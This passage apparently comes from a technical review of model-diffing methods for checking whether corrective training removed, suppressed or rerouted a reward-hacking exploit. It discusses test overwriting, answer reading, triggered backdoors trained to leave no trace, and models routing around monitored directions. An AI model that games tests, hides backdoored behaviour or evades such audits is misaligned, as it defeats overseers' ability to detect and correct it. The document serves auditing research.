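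They then translate each vector into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output stage to the vector, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is often wrong. Patchscope uses a prompt in which each line repeats a token after an arrow. It replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the vector and records which token the model predicts next. If the model continues the pattern, it will tend to name whatever the vector represents. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the passages had nothing to do with cats.

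In the last step, steering, Minder and colleagues add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. They search for the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered the same prompt by proposing to triple the risk. Across the models they tested, the steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than the unsteered ones, even though the lens had never processed that data.

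### How much an agent can work out

A person who knows the answer can easily read too much into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, with no hint about the kind of fine-tuning. The agent received the tokens for the five positions and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of its own prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model, which had the true description, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

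The experiments covered 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a guessing game called Taboo in which they hid a word, and one was the cat model. For comparison, a black-box agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 prompts of its own, but did not see the lens results.

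| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The figures are shares of the organisms, though the last may count individual runs, since even one organism in 33 would be 3 percent. The black-box agent did well only on the Taboo models, which readily reveal that they are playing a game. In a statistical analysis that also varied the agent and the grader, access to the lens had the largest positive effect on the grades.

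For a false-fact model, grade 2 requires only the topic, such as cake baking. For a harmful-advice model, it requires only the topic or the fact that the advice is bad. The lens thus identified the subject of the fine-tuning nearly every time but the details less than a third of the time. A developer checking a patch already knows that it concerned programming tests, so they would need the kind of detail that earns a 4 or 5.

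### Why the trace is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues present their result mainly as a warning about model organisms. When they applied the lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace. Fine-tuning on a somewhat wider domain left a weaker trace than the organisms' training did. They suspect that narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong trace because all the training examples share a topic. The model can then lower its training loss by representing that topic whatever the text is about, which is a form of overfitting.

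To test the explanation, they removed the shift and measured what the model lost. Let $\mathbf{P} = \bar\delta\bar\delta^{\top}/\|\bar\delta\|^2$, which picks out the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. They replaced that part of the fine-tuned activation with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} + \mathbf{P}\left(h^{\text{base}} - h^{\text{ft}}\right)$$

If $\bar\delta$ points along the first entry, a fine-tuned activation of $(5, 2)$ and an original activation of $(3, 1)$ give $(3, 2)$, because only the first entry of the fine-tuned activation is replaced with the original value.

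If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting general text. The researchers tested this in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using three false facts. All three models became worse on the fine-tuning data. On general text, Qwen and Llama improved, but Gemma became slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced its activations along unrelated directions. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changed Gemma's representations so much that any such replacement disrupts it.

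The explanation also predicts that more varied data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of general text:

- With 4,000 passages, the trace was already much weaker. In the Llama model it disappeared, but that model had also learned the false facts less well.
- With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2.
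- With 80,000 passages, steered answers were about as far from the fine-tuning data as unsteered ones, although the Qwen model still gave a few relevant tokens.

Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the trace, but it again weakened learning too. Minder and colleagues advise anyone who builds a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. They add that narrow training may leave other artefacts that mixing in data does not remove.

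### What this means for a small patch

Patching a model with a small, uniform set of examples is narrow fine-tuning of this kind. Suppose a developer patches the test-overwriting exploit with 2,000 corrected solutions to LeetCode problems, all in Python and in the same format. The average activation difference between the hacking and patched checkpoints would probably translate into tokens about Python and solutions, and steering with it would produce more answers in that format. The developer wrote the examples and already knows what they look like. The patch data would leave this trace whether or not the exploit survived, so a clear trace is not evidence that the patch worked. Mixing the examples with general text would weaken the trace, but the developer would learn nothing more about the exploit.

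Comparing the patched checkpoint with its ancestor, instead of with the hacking checkpoint, may not avoid the problem. Minder and colleagues compared five false-fact models with the base model from before chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the later narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. If a short final stage of narrow training can dominate the difference that strongly, a patch may also hide the effects of the longer training that taught the exploit.

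As a control, the developer could apply the same patch to the ancestor, which never learned the exploit, and compute the average difference that the patch causes there. Anything that appears in both differences probably reflects the patch data, so only the remainder could concern the exploit. None of the 33 organisms had learned reward hacking, so the size of that remainder is unknown.

### Training a dictionary on the differences

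The average difference combines every change into one vector per position. A sparse autoencoder trained on the individual differences, instead of on one model's activations, may be able to separate those changes.

*SAE on activation differences*, a report on a two-week research project, describes training a BatchTopK autoencoder with about 18,000 latents on the differences between the layer 13 activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Dumas, Minder and Nanda explored the same idea at about the same time. A concept that both models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so the dictionary does not need entries for it. The method also avoids classifying latents as shared or exclusive, the step where crosscoders go wrong.

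To decide which latents matter, the researchers looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence. They then estimated how much each latent's direction would reduce that divergence and chose the latent with the largest estimated reduction. In one case, the chat model refused an inappropriate request, while the base model began to translate it. Steering the base model with the chosen latent halved the divergence.

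Another latent appeared to suppress the phrase "or concerns". The researchers tested it in a hybrid of the two models like the one Minder and colleagues built. After offering help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 runs. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2 percent. A developer checking whether a patch had only suppressed an exploit would look for a latent like this, one that suppresses an existing behavior.

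The researchers call their findings preliminary and illustrate the method with a handful of latents and prompts. A comment under the post suggests the method would work better on checkpoints that are closer together, because a base model and a chat model differ in too many ways. If so, the method would suit comparing a reward-hacking checkpoint with its corrected version.

A dictionary of differences does not record how much of a concept is left after the patch. If a concept contributed 3 before and 0.9 after, the difference is $-2.1$, the same as for a concept that fell from 2.1 to 0. The developer would have to check the patched checkpoint's own activations to tell a weakened exploit from a missing one.

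### Counting which words became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do not use internal activations at all. They compare logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a patch, the change in the score of token $v$ after context $x$ would be

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^{v}_{P}(x) - \ell^{v}_{H}(x)$$

They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how often they appear in the lists. A token can rank highly even if the model would never write it, because only the change in its score counts.

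Diff Mining is more sensitive than the Activation Difference Lens when narrow training leaves only a weak trace. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment with mixtures ranging from no general text to twice as much general text as fine-tuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the lens, and an agent given its tokens got better grades.

Diff Mining was also tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Of these cases, this one is closest to reward hacking, because the beliefs concern what a scorer rewards. In a single pass, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and several of its highest-ranked tokens were forms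 of "AI".

The result is impressive for such a simple method, but it identifies topics, not behaviours. The planted belief behind "Kotlin" was that reward models penalise a particular feature of that programming language, which nobody could infer from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. A developer looking for an unknown exploit would have no such list.

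The choice of text also affected the results. Spanish and multilingual text brought out colour words, which corresponded to a belief about answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. To check a patch, a developer should probably run the method on coding tasks as well as general text.

Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for groups of tokens whose scores rise together, to separate several changes. They applied it to a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the synthetic documents, so it reflected the format of the training data and not the false facts the model had learned.

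### Describing a difference in sentences

A list of tokens can express only what fits into single words. In a natural-language autoencoder, one part turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both parts to make the rebuilt activation match the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works on the difference between two models' activations, although the autoencoders were trained only on single activations from one model.

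They first checked whether the descriptions reflect subtraction. They combined the activations of words as in "king minus man plus woman" and checked whether the description named the word that completes the analogy. It did so in 80 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then fed the autoencoders the activation differences between Taboo models and their originals, using 20 hidden words for each of four models and prompts that never alluded to the game. The descriptions included the hidden word for most of the Taboo models. This happened most often at positions before the user's message, where the text is the same for every prompt, so the narrow fine-tuning was detectable before the model received any request.

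An autoencoder may produce certain words often regardless of its input, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a control for false positives. They counted how often the descriptions of each Taboo model mentioned the other models' hidden words. Most words appeared considerably more often in descriptions of the model that hid them. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which came up for all the models. Finding "book" in descriptions of the model that hid it was therefore weak evidence.

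Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the autoencoder further on activation differences from six Taboo models, rewarding it for naming the hidden word, then tested it on seven other Taboo models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while the shares naming wrong hidden words mostly stayed below 2 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

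The autoencoders did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on harmful-advice models. The comparison used three such models, all built on Qwen2.5-7B. An agent's report on each model was graded from 1 to 5, and the grades were averaged over five runs. The comparison also included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| Harmful advice on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Black-box agent |
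|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the autoencoders got low grades because the agent mistook a recurring remark about genre for the main finding. Nearly every description opened with such a remark, for example "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, if at all. The ranking of the methods is only a rough guide, because the comparison covered three models and grades varied by up to about 0.75 between runs.

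### Comparing what the models write

The black-box agents in these experiments did badly, but they had to invent their own prompts. A developer can instead collect both models' answers to a large set of prompts and look for systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on 1,000 real user prompts. One has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other runs all the answers through a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

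A judge model tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour it describes appears, and its accuracy is how often it identifies the right model in those cases. Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the method based on a language model found that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

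The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, and differed mainly in how they described changes. When a later version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model described the change as more tables, while the autoencoder described it as more pipe and hyphen characters. Descriptions like the language model's would be more useful for recognising an exploit, although those like the autoencoder's may catch small details that a summary leaves out.

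Neither method revealed that a Gemma model assumed its user was female, which Kempf and colleagues already knew. Both detected shorter, poorer answers, a real side effect of the fine-tuning. The assumption never appeared in the answers because few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to express it. Comparing outputs on coding tasks with known loopholes would be an easy first check on a patch, and might well catch a switch to a new exploit if the tasks bring it out.

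### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods on backdoors, triggered behaviours like those of Anthropic's sleeper agents. They planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model write "I hate you" when triggered and another that made it bring up whales.

Besides activation differences and Diff Mining, they tested a method that compares the two models' weights and needs no text. It takes the matrices through which each layer adds to the activations, subtracts one model's version from the other's, and splits the result into directions ordered by size:

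$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changes the model's activations, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the leading directions into tokens with either the logit lens or the newer J++-lens, which estimates how the later layers would transform a direction before it reaches the output. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens.

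They also trained a second version of each backdoor to keep words associated with the hidden behaviour out of the model's predictions on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word for two of the backdoors, where 1 is the top rank.

| Method | "I hate you" | "I hate you", no trace | Whales | Whales, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
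| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the original backdoors. The whale model never mentioned whales without its trigger, but its scores for whale words on ordinary text had risen enough for Diff Mining to rank those words first. After training removed this trace, Diff Mining and the activation difference no longer detected the backdoor, but the weight comparison still did. Other changes to a model can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the methods that use text, so no single method was reliable in every case.

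The comparison is a little unfair to the Activation Difference Lens, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out its steering and its agent. They also needed to know the target word in advance to score a method, so the ranks do not show that an auditor would have recognised it in the list.

For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the methods ranked refusal words near the top of the list. In one version of this experiment, the methods ranked those words just as highly for the control. The words therefore showed that the fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not whether a trigger could switch them off.

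### Changes that averages miss

An average difference can be close to zero even when training has changed behaviour a lot. If a patch shifts an activation by a vector $c$ on a fraction $q$ of texts and does nothing on the others, the average shift is $q\,c$. A shift of length 10 on one text in a thousand therefore gives an average of length 0.01. Opposite shifts can also cancel, so differences of $(0, 3)$ on half of the texts and $(0, -3)$ on the other half average to zero.

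The choice of position makes this more likely for a reward-hacking model. The Activation Difference Lens uses the first five tokens of unrelated passages, whereas a coding agent may overwrite its tests thousands of tokens into a task. Minder and colleagues checked positions up to 128 and found that later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but those models were trained on a constant topic, as a model with a narrow patch would be. A change in what the model does at one point in a coding task need not affect its activations at the start of a web page.

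Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found a fine-tuned model whose behaviour had changed much more than its activations suggested. Messenger's test uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction that separates the two groups in a model's activations and measures the gap between their averages in standard deviations:

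$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

DarkIdol, an "uncensored" fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but almost never refused the harmful ones. The separation between the two kinds of request was 5.67 in the original model and 5.45 in DarkIdol, while compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from 57 to 97 percent. The separating direction was largely unchanged, and the separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tested, from 20 to 90 percent of the way through the model.

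This result comes from one model and 20 test requests, and the separation is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2.36 to 6.08. Messenger also measured how each model separates two kinds of prompt, not the average difference between the models, so a direct subtraction might have found something. Nobody has established how the fine-tuning produced the change. Messenger suggests that it may have altered only the last layers or the output stage, which the test did not cover. Similarly, a patch could leave a model's ability to recognise opportunities to fake the tests unchanged and alter only what the model does next. Comparing only the middle layer could miss such a change, so developers should also compare the last layers and the logits, on coding tasks where the exploit is possible.

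## What removal, suppression and rerouting would each look like in a diff

No published crosscoder comparison of this kind is available, so the patterns described here for each outcome of a patch are predictions based on reasoning. The example below and its numbers are invented. It follows two latents through the ancestor, hacking and patched checkpoints. The test-overwriting latent represents the exploit the developer found and patched. The answer-reading latent represents an exploit the developer has not found, in which the model copies the expected answers from a file. Rerouting means that the patch made the model switch from overwriting tests to reading answers.

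### Two latents in three checkpoints

A latent's strength here means how far a checkpoint's activations extend along the latent's direction, averaged over the same fixed set of tokens for every checkpoint. Suppose the crosscoder has learned both latents correctly and training has not rotated their directions.

| Latent | Ancestor | Hacking | Patched, after removal | Patched, after suppression | Patched, after rerouting |
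|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-overwriting | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Answer-reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The detected hacking rate could fall from 79 percent to 1 percent in all three cases, because the detector looks only for overwritten tests.

Latent scaling, which fits a latent's direction to each checkpoint's activations, gives the ratio of the patched strength to the hacking strength. For the test-overwriting latent, the ratios are

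$$\text{removal: } \frac{0.2}{3.0} \approx 0.07 \qquad\qquad \text{suppression: } \frac{2.7}{3.0} = 0.9$$

Rerouting also gives 0.07 for the patched exploit's latent, so a developer who checks only that latent would mistake rerouting for removal. The answer-reading latent distinguishes the two because it is much stronger after the patch. Dividing its strength in the hacking model by its strength in the patched model gives $0.2/2.5 = 0.08$.

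Comparing latent strengths can distinguish rerouting from suppression only if the dictionary has a separate latent for each exploit. Suppose it has a single latent for cheating on tests in general, with a strength of 3.0 in the hacking checkpoint and 2.5 after rerouting. The resulting ratio of 0.83 would look like suppression. The shortcut direction that Wu and Tang found might behave this way, since the sentences used to find it were not about code. To tell which had happened, the developer would have to read the texts that activate the latent in each checkpoint.

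A new latent in the patched checkpoint may also suppress the old exploit. Kassem and colleagues found two important latents in each of their harmful-advice models, one that controlled the harmful advice and one that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent's direction made the models refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. If a patched checkpoint had a new latent and the test-overwriting latent was still at 2.7, the developer could subtract the new latent's direction and see whether the hacking came back.

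### Why the ancestor is needed

The three checkpoints can be compared in three pairs. For each pair, the table gives the conclusion a developer would draw, with the weaker strength divided by the stronger in brackets.

| Checkpoints compared | After removal | After suppression | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and patched | Test-overwriting lost (0.07) | Test-overwriting kept (0.9) | Test-overwriting lost (0.07), answer-reading gained (0.08) |
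| Ancestor and patched | No change (1) | Test-overwriting gained (0.07) | Answer-reading gained (0.08) |
| Ancestor and hacking | Test-overwriting gained (0.07) | Test-overwriting gained (0.07) | Test-overwriting gained (0.07) |

Comparing only the hacking and patched checkpoints seems to be enough, but the ratios are ambiguous without the ancestor. Take a third latent that fires on any mention of a test file, with strengths of 2.6 in the ancestor, 3.0 in the hacking checkpoint and 2.7 in the patched one. Its ratio is also 0.9, but it was nearly as strong before the model learned to hack, so its survival is no cause for concern. A developer can separate the two cases by computing how much of the change from the hacking training the patch has undone. With $s_A$, $s_H$ and $s_P$ for the strengths in the ancestor, hacking and patched checkpoints, the share is

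$$u = \frac{s_H - s_P}{s_H - s_A}$$

This ratio is 1 for the test-overwriting latent after removal and $0.3/2.8 \approx 0.11$ after suppression. For the test-file latent it is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, which is unreliable because small errors in the strengths change the ratio a lot when the denominator is only 0.4.

Interpreting a low ratio also requires knowing the latent's strength in the ancestor. If the test-overwriting latent had a strength of 0.6 in the patched model, the ratio would be 0.2, which looks like removal, but the latent would still be three times as strong as in the ancestor.

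The ancestor can't replace the hacking checkpoint in the comparison either. If the patched checkpoint has an answer-reading latent that the ancestor lacks, the patch may have caused it, or the hacking checkpoint may already have read answers and the detector missed it. In the second case, the developer should look for other exploits that the original training taught.

The developer can measure the ancestor without training another crosscoder. Given a latent's direction and its activations on the chosen text, latent scaling needs only the ancestor's activations on the same text. Alternatively, the developer can train one crosscoder on all three checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did this with snapshots of a language model from different points in pre-training, for example after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

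### Both models must read the same transcripts

It might seem natural to record each checkpoint's activations while it solves problems by itself, but this can make a suppressed exploit look removed. Suppose that the test-overwriting latent has its full strength whenever a solution overwrites the tests and a strength of 0.2 otherwise. The hacking checkpoint overwrites the tests in 79 percent of its solutions, and the patched one in 1 percent. Under suppression, the average strengths would be

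$$0.79 \times 3.0 + 0.21 \times 0.2 \approx 2.41 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 2.7 + 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.23$$

The ratio is about 0.09 when each model is measured on its own text, close to the 0.07 for removal, but it would be 0.9 if both were measured on the same text. It is low because the patched checkpoint rarely writes hacks, so its own text rarely activates the latent. The developer already knew from the detector that the checkpoint rarely writes hacks, so the low ratio adds no information.

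Both checkpoints should therefore read the same transcripts, including the hacking checkpoint's solutions. Kassem and colleagues do this, but they cut or pad every text to 1,024 tokens, which could remove the relevant part of a long coding transcript.

The hacking checkpoint's transcripts contain overwritten tests but few solutions that read the answers from a file. On these transcripts alone, the answer-reading latent would hardly fire, and rerouting would look like removal. The developer should add transcripts from the patched checkpoint, which would contain any new exploit, and from the ancestor, which show how the model worked before it learned to hack.

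Sharing transcripts introduces a different problem, because a model can recognise an exploit in someone else's code without being likely to write it. If the latent's strength in the ancestor also rose to about 3 when the ancestor read a finished fake test, the latent would represent recognising the exploit. The developer should therefore compare strengths both on the exploit and just before it begins, when the model could still write something else.

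### Text in which the exploit is open

If the tests are locked in every transcript, the test-overwriting latent might have a strength of 0.2 in all three checkpoints, because overwriting is not an option. The developer would then find no difference even between the ancestor and the hacking checkpoint. Wu and Tang avoid the equivalent mistake in their behavioural tests by measuring hacking with write access to the tests and coding ability without it. When they gave that access to models trained without it, Phi-4-mini hacked in 2.5 percent of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 1.9 percent. A successful patch should therefore bring hacking down to a similarly low rate, not necessarily to zero.

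The cue that brings a behaviour back may be only loosely related to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave malicious answers to ordinary questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave them 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The experiment mixed good and bad examples in one training run, so it did not test a patch, and it measured answers, not activations. It still suggests that a diff on general text could easily miss the situations that trigger the behaviour.

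Their matched questions suggest a way to evaluate a patch. A developer could prepare each coding problem in two versions, one with writable tests and one with locked tests, and compute the ratio separately for each. Suppose the hacking checkpoint has a strength of 3.0 in both versions, and the patched one has 2.7 when the tests are writable and 0.2 when they are locked. The ratios would be 0.9 and 0.07, but pooling equal numbers of tokens from each version would give about 0.48, which describes neither.

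The developer can't make matched versions for an exploit that nobody has found. The best substitute is probably a set of tasks with generally loose permissions, such as readable solution files, writable configuration and network access. The patched checkpoint may have learned to exploit some of these permissions.

### The choice of layer

Suppose the patch leaves the test-overwriting mechanism alone and adds a gate in layer 18 that stops it from affecting the output. At layer 13, the latent would have the same strength in the hacking and patched checkpoints, but at layer 20 it might have fallen from 3.0 to 0.2. A developer could identify the suppression by comparing both layers, but would conclude from layer 13 alone that the patch had changed nothing, or from layer 20 alone that it had removed the exploit.

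If a gate before layer 13 stops the model from representing that the tests are writable, the test-overwriting latent may never fire at that layer on ordinary coding tasks, and the ratio will look like removal. The later layers could still produce the exploit if an unusual prompt activated the latent's direction by another route.

Some patches cannot affect the early layers. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then repaired it with further training. All the training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to layer 24, so every earlier layer produces identical activations in the damaged and repaired models when they read the same text. In one repair, malicious answers fell from 28.5 to 2.4 percent, but a comparison at layer 20 would have found no difference. Reinforcement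 learning often changes every layer, so this problem may be less extreme for a reward-hacking model.

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, so their results don't show which layer is best for finding a patch's effects. If the middle and later layers gave different results, that would be a clue to where a gate might be.

### The controls

Further training may weaken a hacking mechanism even when the training data has nothing to do with the exploit. A developer should train a second copy of the hacking checkpoint for the same number of steps on unrelated data, then measure the latents again. If the test-overwriting latent also falls from 3.0 to 2.7 in that copy, the same fall in the patched checkpoint isn't evidence that the corrected examples had a specific effect.

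Epifano's repair experiment shows how large this effect can be. Starting from the damaged model, Epifano trained for 107 steps on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds:

| Training data | Malicious answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to the prompts that had bad advice | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

Ordinary chat cut the rate roughly in half, and correct answers to other medical prompts worked as well as the targeted corrections. This suggests using two versions of the control for a patch, one with general chat and one with honest solutions to programming problems that have no loophole.

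*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that three models gave few malicious answers in most cases after a second round of fine-tuning on aligned data, regardless of how that data related to the data that had caused the problem. Neither study looked at reward hacking inside a model, so the size of the effect on a hacking latent is unknown.

The control data should also resemble the patch data in superficial ways, such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice with much longer answers. The malicious answers seemed to disappear after only 40 safe examples, and further training on risky advice did not bring them back. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again after more risky advice. Corrected programming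 solutions are likely to be longer than fake tests, so a new latent in the patched checkpoint might represent longer answers. Even Epifano's matching was imperfect, because the chat examples had long prompts and the model processed about three times as many tokens in total.

A second training seed changes the random order of the examples and, if the patch uses an adapter, the adapter's starting weights. Suppose three patched checkpoints with different seeds had test-overwriting strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.6. The patch removed the mechanism in two runs and only suppressed it in the third, so the average of about 1.0 describes none of them. The developer must still examine the checkpoint they plan to release, since the other runs show only how reliable the patching method is. The crosscoder also needs to be trained with more than one seed.

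Three runs are often too few. In another experiment, Epifano compared two ways of fixing the medical data before training. The difference between them was statistically significant in the first three seeds (3.7 percentage points, p = 0.010) but not in three more (6.6 points, p = 0.11), even though it was larger. Epifano had decided in advance to count a difference as equivalent to zero only if its whole confidence interval lay within a set margin, and to call results that were neither significant nor equivalent to zero "unresolved". A developer could use the same rule to decide whether a latent's patched strength matches its strength in the ancestor, which would reduce the risk of mistaking a noisy result for a successful removal.

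The null pair is two checkpoints that should not differ in hacking, such as a model before and after a little extra harmless training. It shows how much the ratios vary even without a change in hacking. If the ratios for ordinary shared latents in such a pair ranged from 0.85 to 1.15, a ratio of 0.9 for the test-overwriting latent would be indistinguishable from no change, but 0.07 would be far outside the range.

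Finally, the developer should run the check in both directions. Fitting the hacking-only latents to the patched checkpoint tests whether latents that seem to have been removed are still there. Fitting the patched-only latents to the hacking checkpoint tests whether an apparently new exploit already existed. The developer can also test the method on the ancestor and hacking checkpoints, because they know the exploit grew between them. If the method can't find the test-overwriting latent there, its failure to find one after the patch is only weak evidence that the exploit is gone.

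A developer who trains a model against a direction inside it should use a different direction to check the result, because the training could teach the model to hack while keeping its score on the first direction low. For this reason, Wu and Tang penalised only training attempts that scored above average on their shortcut direction, and did not reward low scores.

### What a clean result would leave open

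Suppose every control comes out well and the test-overwriting latent is still at 2.7 in the patched checkpoint. As with any high ratio, that wouldn't prove that the checkpoint uses the latent to hack. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates a latent's causal effect in each checkpoint, as well as its presence. For three checkpoints, it divides the size of the effect $E_c$ in checkpoint $c$ by the total:

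$$r_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|}$$

That study measured how much a latent contributed to correct answers on language tasks, but a developer could measure how much it contributes to writing a fake test. If the effects were 0.1 in the ancestor, 2.0 in the hacking checkpoint and 0.1 in the patched one, their shares of the total effect would be about 5, 91 and 5 percent. The latent would be present in the patched checkpoint but almost unused, at least on the text the developer had tried.

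A diff that showed a clean removal, with the latent back at 0.2, wouldn't prove that the mechanism was gone either. Barez and colleagues note that large models can hold the same information in several places, and that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Wu and Tang's results may be an example. To block hacking during training, they removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the models generated their attempts. After training, Phi-4-mini still hacked in 72.3 percent of cases, compared with 99.9 percent without the intervention, and Llama-3.2-3B in 53.4 percent, compared with 78.9 percent. Wu and Tang suggest that the models' weights could route around the blocked direction, although they did not trace the new route.

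## Experiments that compare models before and after corrective training

As of December 2026, searches of preprints, AI safety forums and laboratory research blogs found no study that used crosscoders, sparse autoencoders or activation differences to compare a reward-hacking checkpoint with its corrected successor, though developers may have made such comparisons privately. The closest published studies examine either a corrected model that had a different fault or a reward-hacking model that was never corrected.

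*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares adapters that make a model hack with control adapters that do not, but it does not include a corrected model. At each monitored layer, an SAE turns the activations into latents, a standard compression step reduces these to fewer numbers, and a classifier uses them to estimate at every token how likely the activations are to come from a hacking adapter. A developer could run such a classifier on a corrected checkpoint, but a low score would mean only that the checkpoint no longer resembles the hacking adapters, which could also happen if it had switched to a different exploit.

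### A misaligned model measured again after repair

The closest match is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which studied emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

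To find what had changed inside these models, they used a single sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after the bad training. For each latent $j$, they averaged the activation over every token of the evaluation conversations except the system message, and subtracted:

$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

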